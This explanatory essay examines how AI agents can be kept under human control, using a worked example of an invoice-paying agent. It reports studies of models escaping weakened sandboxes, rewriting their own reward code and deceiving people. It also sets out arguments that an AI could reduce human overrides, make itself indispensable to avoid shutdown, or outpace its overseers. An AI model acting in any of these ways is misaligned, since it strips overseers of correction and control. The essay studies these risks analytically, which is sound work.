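A spending cap limits the damage an agent can do within its permissions, but the total also depends on how soon somebody notices:

*worst-case loss = daily cap × days until somebody notices*

Suppose the cap is £60,000 a day and the firm compares its payments with the bank statement every five days. A forger who controls the agent could take £300,000 between checks. Cutting the cap to £12,000 would reduce this to £60,000, but it would also block the genuine £48,000 bill for oak panels. Checking the statement every day would also limit the loss to £60,000, without blocking the bill, provided that whoever checks it can recognise a bad payment.

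Credentials are the passwords and keys that prove to other software who is making a request. If an agent uses its manager's credentials, it has all the manager's powers, and nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. The firm also can't lock out the agent without locking out the manager. An agent should have its own credentials, and the firm can also divide credentials among programs. For example, the agent that reads invoices would have no key to the bank. A simple program would hold that key and pay only accounts that someone in purchasing had confirmed. Hidden text in an invoice might still corrupt a proposed payment, but the program would not send money to an unconfirmed account.

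Outside services need to recognise agents too. A bank can set a lower cap for agents only if it can tell the agent from the manager. One solution is for the agent's software to sign each request digitally with a secret key and for the receiving site to check the signature with a public key. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests this way. Seven agents had stable identifiers and network addresses that sites could verify, while six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's agent, Comet, because Comet did not identify itself. A signature shows only which product made a request, so the bank would still need to connect that product to the furniture maker, which answers for the payment.

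Firms already set limits like these for trusted employees without first establishing whether each person is honest, and they can do the same for agents. The comparison is weaker on deterrence, because a firm can't threaten an agent with dismissal or prison as it can an employee who is tempted to steal. A flaw in a model also affects every agent that runs on it, whereas one dishonest clerk doesn't make the others dishonest.

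### Who holds which lever

The furniture maker can't set all of these limits itself, so its local control depends partly on other companies. The levers divide roughly as follows:

| Party | What it can limit | What it can't easily see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves and who may use it | What each firm connects its agent to |
| Agent platform | The tools on offer, the default approvals and the logs | The inside of a model it buys from others, and its customers' circumstances |
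| Operator | The task, the permissions, the caps and the staff | How the model and the platform work inside |
| User, such as a clerk | Individual requests, and often whether a task continues | The permissions the operator has set |
| Outside service, such as a bank | Which requests it accepts | Why the agent made them |

A single company may have several ways to control an agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around ChatGPT Agent, and it can see how people use the product. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the set-up to customers. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

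As a result, the platform may assume that each customer has set a spending cap, while the furniture maker assumes that the product came with one. Barrett and colleagues note that when many parties could set a safety limit, none of them may feel responsible for doing so. An easy remedy is for the firm to also state, in the record of safeguards that Manheim and Homewood ask for, who enforces each limit and how anyone would know if it stopped working.

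Such a record requires information that developers often don't publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, which confines an agent to an environment with limited access to files, tools and networks. Another nine had no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Seven of the 13 business platforms had documented safeguards that customers could set up, but no documented sandboxing. For 25 agents, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Four agents that could run by themselves had no documented way to stop them.

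Missing documents don't prove that safeguards are missing. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence and did not test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments, and the data stop at the end of 2025. But a furniture maker choosing a product has much the same information, and probably less time to look for it.

Almost all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A firm that buys a second agent to check the first may therefore get the same model twice, with the same blind spots. A fixed rule or a bank's own fraud check would be a more independent safeguard.

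### Whether agents stay within their limits

A limit may have a gap that nobody has noticed, so it matters what an agent does when it finds one. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.

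Anthropic also reported progress when it released its Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani made their scenarios deliberately tempting, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. The results still suggest that a firm shouldn't count on an agent to respect a limit that the software doesn't enforce. If the furniture maker leaves the manager's bank password in a shared folder, a rule against using it protects the firm less than removing it would.

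Instructions do help. In the same tests, two simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a tool to report weaknesses. At best, that would reduce a rate of one in four to one in a hundred. Reports also let the firm close gaps that the next agent could otherwise use. But both measures depend on the model's cooperation, which a hijacked agent may not give.

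### When the limits are wrong

Nobody can write limits for every case in advance. Suppose a bank collapses and 40 of the furniture maker's suppliers change their accounts in the same week. The list of approved accounts blocks every payment to the new accounts, as the firm intended, and purchasing can confirm only eight of them a day. The last suppliers to be confirmed will wait a week for their money, and some may go out of business.

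According to Chin and colleagues, rules that keep an agent in line with the firm's goals also leave it fewer ways to respond to something unusual. They draw on Di Nucci, who argues that people sometimes have to give up control of details to keep control of what matters more. A firm that never loosens its limits may protect its payments but harm its business.

Somebody must therefore decide when to change a limit, and that person can make it too loose or too strict. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations often relax a safeguard after a quiet period, as if the absence of accidents proved it unnecessary. They cite the engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that control systems often weaken as people grow complacent or fail to update their understanding of a system as it changes. A firm may raise a cap in March, skip a statement check in May and add a shared password in July. Each change seems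 harmless until someone exploits all three with a forged invoice. Regular audits can catch this drift, and firms can also limit it by returning any loosened limit to its old value after a week unless someone renews the change.

Tightening a limit can also be hard because the firm may have come to depend on the agent. If the furniture maker has dismissed every clerk who could pay invoices by hand, its manager will hesitate to suspend the agent on payday, even with good reason. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI customer service assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and the company cut back on hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback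 for any work the systems take over.

Defenders of limits can reply that people are better placed to make these decisions than to approve single payments. A manager who changes a cap once a month can spend an hour on it and ask a colleague to confirm it, whereas a clerk with 300 payments to approve has 24 seconds for each. This argument is strong when changes are rare and the firm has time to consider them, but neither is true in the week of the bank collapse. The person who can add accounts to the list then has to judge 40 new ones while suppliers phone to ask for their money, and at least one caller may be a forger.

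## The case that highly capable agents cannot be kept under control

A person who has to judge 40 new bank accounts in a week is short of time, but knows what a forged account is and could get most decisions right with more help. Approval, supervision and fixed limits all depend on people having at least that much understanding. Some researchers expect agents to become so capable that people no longer understand enough to judge what they do, and think humans will then lose control whatever safeguards they use. These researchers mostly mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, but parts of their case apply to much weaker systems.

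### Five abilities people would need

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case in *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025). He directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Aguirre expects AI to absorb power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, rather than give power to whoever holds it, as a tool does. He concludes that the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

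He says people have meaningful control only if a system has five properties. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent and to an imagined successor that is far more capable:

| Property | With the invoice agent | How it could fail with the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | The manager reads the log and sees why the agent paid | The reasons involve ideas that nobody at the firm can follow |
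| Goal modification | The manager tells the agent to pay late instead of early | The agent has signed contracts that commit the firm to paying early |
| Behavioural boundaries | The software caps each payment | The agent gets the same result by a route the cap doesn't cover |
| Decision override | The manager rejects a payment | The manager can't tell which decisions to reject |
| Emergency shutdown | The manager cuts off the agent's access | Copies are running elsewhere |

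Of Aguirre's five requirements for meaningful control, comprehensibility makes monitoring possible, shutdown lets people stop the agent, and the other three let them change what it does. Because he requires all five, people could lose meaningful control in his sense and still be able to switch the system off, which would be much better than having none of the five.

Aguirre argues that people could not keep these abilities with a superintelligence because it would resist and outpace them, and because competition would stop them from using the safeguards they had.

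### Would a capable agent resist?

Aguirre considers control inherently adversarial. It sets people against a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks people would lose regardless of the constraints they started with. This argument depends on the system having some reason to resist.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reason that requires no hostility. In a simplified version, an agent's goal is worth *V* to it, and there is a probability *q* that a human will override the agent and the goal will fail. The agent can then expect to achieve

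*(1 − q) × V*

Lowering *q* from 10% to 5% raises this from 0.90*V* to 0.95*V*, whatever the goal is. *The Veto Variable* applies this reasoning even to an AI whose goal is human welfare. Such an AI would have a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, even though it would have no reason to harm them. In the extreme case, people would keep a formal veto they could never use.

This reasoning fails if the agent treats an override as evidence about its goal or as a correction of its own mistakes. Having a reason to resist is also not enough to make an agent try. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI counts as seeking a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to one. That choice is rational only if the AI also sees a realistic chance of success. A superintelligence might have a good chance of a takeover, while an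 invoice agent with access to one bank account has little chance.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disputes the assumption that a misaligned AI would come into conflict with humans. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties with different goals often cooperate or avoid each other, and it expects the same of an AI whose goals differ from ours. But this comparison assumes that both sides are powerful, and Aguirre argues that humans would not be. An AI that merely avoids humans is also not under their control, so the paper's argument answers the fear of extinction better than it answers the claim that control would fail.

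Aguirre's argument from conflict therefore holds for systems that pursue a settled goal and learn nothing from being overruled. Whether designers can avoid building such systems is an open technical question.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's argument from speed is meant to apply even to a perfectly loyal AI. He imagines a company that runs at 50 times the speed of its human chief executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. In Clark's (2025) account in *Import AI 435*, the well-meaning staff find ways to bypass the executive because they can't get anything done while they wait for an answer. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

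The furniture maker's manager needed five minutes and ten seconds to stop a payment. An agent running 50 times faster than a person could do more than four hours of human work in that time. But if the bank won't release the money without the manager's approval, the agent still can't spend it. Speed removes control only where people let the agent continue without them, or where making it wait is dangerous.

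In *AI* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Aguirre imagined inventing a fusion reactor for someone a thousand times slower than himself. Waiting to hear whether they wanted 10 gigawatts or 100 would take so long that he would probably decide for himself. The person in charge could forbid him from making important choices alone, but would then get the reactor much later. The speed argument therefore depends partly on how much delay people are willing to accept.

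Complexity is harder to deal with, because waiting doesn't help a manager who can't understand the plan. Aguirre compares a human in charge of a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He has also put the point formally, using Ashby's law of requisite variety. If variety is measured in bits, and each kind of disturbance needs its own response, the law says that

*variety left in the outcome ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses*

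If an agent can go wrong in 2²⁰ ways (about a million) and the manager has 2⁵ responses (32), at least 15 of the 20 bits are beyond the manager's control.

However, the law counts only disturbances that affect something the controller cares about and that need different responses. If all million faults end in a payment to an unapproved account, a single lock on the bank account stops them all. A person can therefore control a few outcomes of a process without understanding most of it. Aguirre's side can answer that a superintelligence might cause harm in ways nobody had thought to block. Fixed limits have the same weakness with ordinary agents, on a far smaller scale.

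### Competition

Aguirre's remaining argument is that pressures on companies and governments would undermine strong safeguards even if engineers knew how to build them. Developers are racing each other, businesses save money by delegating work to AI, and autonomous systems may spread.

Anthropic's move away from approval by default in its coding agent is an early sign of this pressure. But such pressures are not inevitable. Aguirre himself points out in the podcast that nearly every other major industry has regulators and safety standards.

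Aguirre also accepts that a technical route to a controlled superintelligence might exist. Developers would build formally verified systems, meaning systems mathematically proved to meet a specification, and gradually expand their abilities. This would require reversing current priorities almost completely. He therefore argues that people will not keep control on the present path, which is easier to defend than the claim that they never could.

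### Obedience, common sense and delegation

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objects in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that researchers have invested in controlling advanced AI without first establishing that control is possible. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

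He bases part of his case on a scale of four kinds of control. Suppose the finance manager is annoyed about damaged panels and types "Stop paying the oak supplier".

- **Explicit control.** The agent takes the order literally. It stops every payment, including money the firm owes for undamaged panels, and the supplier sues.
- **Implicit control.** The agent applies common sense. It pays what the firm already owes for sound panels and stops everything else.
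- **Intention-based control**, which Yampolskiy calls aligned control. The agent works out that the manager wants compensation. It withholds only the disputed sum and drafts a complaint.
- **Delegated control.** The manager types nothing. The agent notices the damage and changes supplier because it believes the firm would approve.

Further down this list, the agent makes fewer literal-minded mistakes, but the manager decides less and finds the agent's behaviour harder to predict, so Yampolskiy thinks safety and control trade off against each other. Uuk and colleagues place this trade-off in the two middle kinds, because they regard purely literal obedience as unsafe and full delegation as already a loss of control.

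Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that explicit control can't be complete. If a person orders a system to disobey, it can't obey without disobeying, so no system can follow every conceivable order. This is a minor problem for the furniture maker, whose software could reject a contradictory order just as it would reject a payment of minus £5.

The trade-off is a more serious problem, but it isn't absolute. An agent that asks "Do you mean only the damaged panels?" learns what the manager wants and leaves the decision to the manager. An agent that understands the manager well may also be easier to predict than one that takes orders literally, just as a clerk with 20 years' service is. The trade-off becomes severe when there is no time to ask, or when the agent's judgement is so much better than the manager's that following an order would do harm.

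Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's standard for safety is also very demanding, since he argues that partial safety means nothing when humanity's survival is at stake. A measure that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would still be very valuable.

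Aguirre draws a related distinction between being safe and being in control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. Employees may follow a chief executive's orders while disagreeing with all of them. Aguirre doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, so he thinks human survival would probably depend on its being aligned, meaning that it would care about people without taking orders from them.

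### Handing over decisions until stopping costs too much

People could also lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture even if every AI system did exactly what its operator told it. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, that need shrinks. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and a firm that keeps human staff may lose business to one that doesn't.

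The same process can happen within a single firm. Suppose the manager sees signs that the agent is about to send £300,000 to forgers, and puts the chance at 5%. The expected loss is £15,000. In the agent's first year, the manager could suspend it and hire temporary clerks for £4,000, so suspending it makes sense. Five years later, the firm has no one who can do the work, and its suppliers deal only with other agents. Suspending the agent would now close the workshop for two weeks and cost £120,000. The manager would have to be at least 40% sure of the fraud for that to make financial sense, so at 5% the manager leaves the agent running, even though the stop button still works.

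An agent could deliberately avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt (2023) show in *Human Control* that an agent can do this even if it obeys every shutdown request and keeps its human vigilant, meaning that the human requests a shutdown whenever one is needed. If shutting the agent down would do enough damage, a vigilant human has no need to request it. This result is partly reassuring, because the agent has to provide enough benefit to make keeping it worthwhile. But that standard is low if the agent itself has made shutdown ruinous, since it only has to be better than that outcome.

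In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the same process for a whole society. People transfer important decisions to AI, become less able to influence events, and lose any realistic way of regaining that influence. They may still have the authority to shut the systems down, but no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Delegation alone doesn't prove that this has happened, so Sienicki and Sienicki would also check whether people still have effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

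The gradual route requires the least speculation about technology, since it needs neither superintelligence nor a rebellious machine. It is weaker at showing that the loss of control would be permanent. A society that sees its dependence growing can keep spare capacity, as electricity companies do. Failing to do so would be a political choice, which later governments might reverse. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that reversing it gets harder as voters lose economic and political influence.

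### What experiments have shown

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies to see how well experiments support the fear that AI agents will seek power and escape control. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to such behavior. For each study, three researchers separately judged whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

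| Property | Number of assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
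| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative, because the studies conflict |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about its own circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the studies point towards the property but have serious limitations. It is not an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues give the same rating to loss of control as a whole.

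The experiments show that some models have behaved in worrying ways under laboratory conditions. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In under 1% of later attempts, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against cheating did not eliminate this behavior. Several other studies found models deceiving people, but usually after the researchers had given the model a goal and strong hints that deception would help achieve it.

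No study scored highly on whether its findings would apply in real use. The researchers often could not tell whether a model was reasoning strategically or role-playing, and they mostly tested each property alone, although a system would probably need several at once to escape control. Researchers may never get findings that apply in real use for the most dangerous abilities, because they can't responsibly let a model make a realistic attempt to escape.

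The review favoured influential studies, which probably means striking ones, and the evidence was still weak. But it covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its doubts about situational awareness in particular are little guide to the models of late 2026, and even for the older models, the verdict on situational awareness changes from implausible to plausible if the studies are graded more generously. The review also excludes the gradual handover of decisions. The evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Aguirre's main claims, which concern systems more capable than any in the review.

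Some theoretical work supports this argument. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and others that, for most possible reward functions, an agent's best strategy is to keep many options open, which is a form of seeking power. The proof applies to agents that always follow the best strategy, and it doesn't establish that training produces such agents.

Experts who give timescales have to go beyond this evidence. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for really helping, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano has worked on this problem for many years, so his warning deserves attention, but it is one expert's judgement.

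Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, was less definite in a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and that AI companies' plans for aligning it might work. But he sees no compelling evidence that those plans would still work once systems go from human-level to superhuman.

### An agent that wants correction

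One reply to Aguirre relies on the exception in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent is unsure whether it has understood its goal, it has a reason to allow an override, because it can learn from one. The invoice agent might treat a rejected payment as a sign that it had misread the firm's wishes. Researchers have studied this idea in a model called the off-switch game. The reply's weakness is that an agent learns less from each override as it understands people better. A superintelligence might conclude that it already knew what the manager would say and why the manager was wrong.

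A highly capable agent might still accept correction for other reasons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that, in a world with many other agents, it could see the value of human trust and legitimate institutions. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt that such restraint would last. Roman dictators and modern emergency governments accepted limits on their power, but that power tended to expand when the conditions that held it in check weakened. They also depended on other people's cooperation, which a superintelligence might not need.

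### Guards without goals of their own

Another reply is to have a different kind of AI guard the agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part develops theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guard, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if

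*P(harm | action, data) > τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that people choose. Since the guard wants nothing, it should have no reason to help the agent escape or to protect itself from shutdown.

The guard would still have to predict the effects of the agent's plans, so it might need to be nearly as capable as the agent. People would also have to define harm. Small risks also accumulate. Suppose the guard permits any action with less than a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. If agents take ten million actions just under that threshold, the expected number of disasters is almost ten. The threshold has to become stricter as agents act more often, and the guard has to be accurate at probabilities too small to test directly.

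Aguirre favours the related approach of not combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable at a single task, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not very general. A calendar assistant doesn't need to know nuclear physics. This approach would keep many of the benefits of AI without the systems that Aguirre thinks nobody can control. He doesn't expect companies to take it on their own, because they can earn more from systems that do everything, so it would probably require regulation.

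### Keeping what matters without giving every order

People may not need to command every system to keep what they care about. Citizens don't tell judges how to decide a case or central banks where to set interest rates, and most would be worse off if they did. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, as Chin and colleagues define it, humanity could stay in control of its future while AI systems made most of the decisions.

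This is a good answer to the claim that people must understand each decision. A fern can't run General Motors, but it could do well if the company reliably watered it. But the fern would have no recourse if the company stopped, whereas citizens can replace a government that fails them. Judges and central bankers also live in the society they serve and depend on other people's cooperation. For the comparison to work with AI, people would need to keep some way to notice that their interests were suffering and change the arrangement. They could give up most of Aguirre's five abilities over individual systems, but they would still need something like them over the systems as a whole.

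### Whether full control is desirable

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption, made in most of this debate, that more control would be better. Self-control is usually a virtue, but complete control over another person is wrong. Nyholm argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least symbolically, because the relationship resembles the domination of a person. If an AI system is more like an extension of its user, controlling it may be a form of self-control. But giving up control of a powerful humanlike robot could be dangerous.

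Daniela Vacek replied in *Two remarks on the new AI control problem* (2023) that people could aim for considerable control instead of complete control, and that considerable control over another person isn't always wrong. Parents have it over young children, and it is also legitimate in some relationships where one person acts for another or answers for what the other does. An operator who answers for an agent could have a similar claim to control it.

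Vacek's reply works well for the invoice agent, which doesn't resemble a person and whose operator has to pay for its mistakes. It is less convincing for a future system with interests of its own, since parents are supposed to use their control for the child's benefit and give it up as the child matures. If a system might have such interests, its operator could at least design the emergency stop to pause the system and preserve its state. That would protect people from the agent while they worked out what, if anything, they owed it.

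## Do human overseers catch an agent's mistakes?

Overseers catch some of an agent's mistakes but miss many others, and they often feel sure that nothing is wrong. How much this matters depends on what a firm asks them to do. A manager who approves every consequential payment has to be attentive each time, even after hundreds of approvals, so lapses of attention weaken the case for this arrangement. Supervision by exception, where a manager steps in only when something looks wrong, is harder to justify if managers are slow or confused when they pick up a task they were not doing. Limits set beforehand depend less on anyone being alert when a payment is made.

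### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if, and only if, they meet four conditions. The finance manager could fail any of them:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The manager loses this power if the hold button does nothing after the payment run has started. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option.
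- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. A manager who sees only the word "matched" doesn't know whether anyone compared the account number with the supplier's file.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their mind on the job. A manager who has watched harmless payments scroll past since eight in the morning may no longer be able to.
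- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason to look away.

A person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues shorten their definition of effective oversight to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

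People who expect to explain their decisions may take more care over them, but requiring explanations can also backfire. If the furniture maker demands a written report for every payment the manager holds, and none for those the manager approves, then approving a doubtful payment is less trouble than stopping it.

Taking away an overseer's power may also make them feel less connected to the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding is about how participants felt and doesn't show that they supervised worse.

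### Mistakes that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on knowledge and attention. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

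Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

They had not been idle. In nearly every case they did more than the compulsory check, but their efforts fell short at different points:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some further check | 65 |
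| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test of this kind.

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. To catch this, a participant had to test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. An invoice agent that ignored credit notes for damaged panels would be just as hard to catch, because every invoice without a credit note would look right.

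Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, which suggests that the clerk with 24 seconds per payment will struggle to catch mistakes.

The study is also relevant to supervision by exception, which relies on a warning to bring people back to the work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, but the second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best.

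The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Real overseers may do better on work they know well, but they may do worse when errors are rare. The agent in this study was wrong in two tasks out of three, while a clerk who sees one bad payment in 1,000 gets far fewer reminders to look closely.

The detection rate affects which payments are worth checking. The earlier break-even point of about £3,800 was based on the manager catching 70% of bad payments. It rises to about £6,800 if the manager catches 39%, and to about £29,000 at 9%, the rate after an intervening success. The £48,000 payment for oak panels is worth checking at all three rates. Even when detection is poor, it therefore still makes sense to have the manager review large, irreversible payments, but there is much less reason to review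 mid-sized ones.

### Giving up a correct answer

Overseers can also abandon a correct judgement because a machine's suggestion contradicts it. This is a form of automation bias, a problem that long predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

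Physicians in one study trusted a language model more selectively. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones.

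Physicians were misled mostly when the evidence for the model's wrong answer looked good. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so part of the gap may come from questions that were confusing anyway. Still, a manager faces the same difficulty when an agent attaches an order and a delivery note to each payment. The attachments help the manager approve genuine invoices, but they also make it easier for a forged invoice with a real order number to get approved.

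People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

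These physicians received advice but made the decision themselves. A manager who approves an agent's payments usually sees the proposal before forming their own view, so they have less basis for rejecting it if it is wrong.

### How design wears people out

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame this decline on the way companies build and deploy agents.

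Some researchers argue that supervising an agent interrupts the user's own work. The agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them. To judge a request for approval, the user has to remember the plan, know what the agent has done so far and foresee what the next step will cause, but the interface offers little help with any of this. Since most requests are routine, people answer them by habit and find it hard to switch to slow, careful analysis when an unusual one appears.

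Users' own accounts are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the way people reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that allows every action, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks harmless, but approving it also approves any code inside the script. Because these reports cover only problems, they can't show how often approval works.

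Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesise that user fatigue could make agents worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these would make the next reviewer even less careful.

### The irony of automation

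The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation leaves people to handle its failures but takes away the routine work that taught them how. As automation becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer, and people are less prepared to handle them.

Suppose a clerk used to process 1,000 invoices a month by hand, ten of them difficult. The clerk knew which supplier always rounds up its delivery charge and which one sends duplicates in December. Now an agent handles 990 of the invoices and passes the ten difficult ones to the clerk. Over two years, the clerk sees 240 invoices instead of 24,000, and a new clerk never learns what a normal invoice looks like.

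People who only watch a process gradually lose skill, and they also lose track of what is happening in it. If the agent stops in the middle of a payment run and calls the manager, the manager has to find out which suppliers it has paid, which it was about to pay, and why it stopped, all of which delays the decision. Bainbridge's irony applies more to supervision by exception than to approval, because handling exceptions is the only work the person still does.

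There is only limited evidence for the argument that people lose skills when they work with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into overreliance and earlier automation, on developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". None of this measures how quickly people who supervise an agent for years lose the ability to do so.

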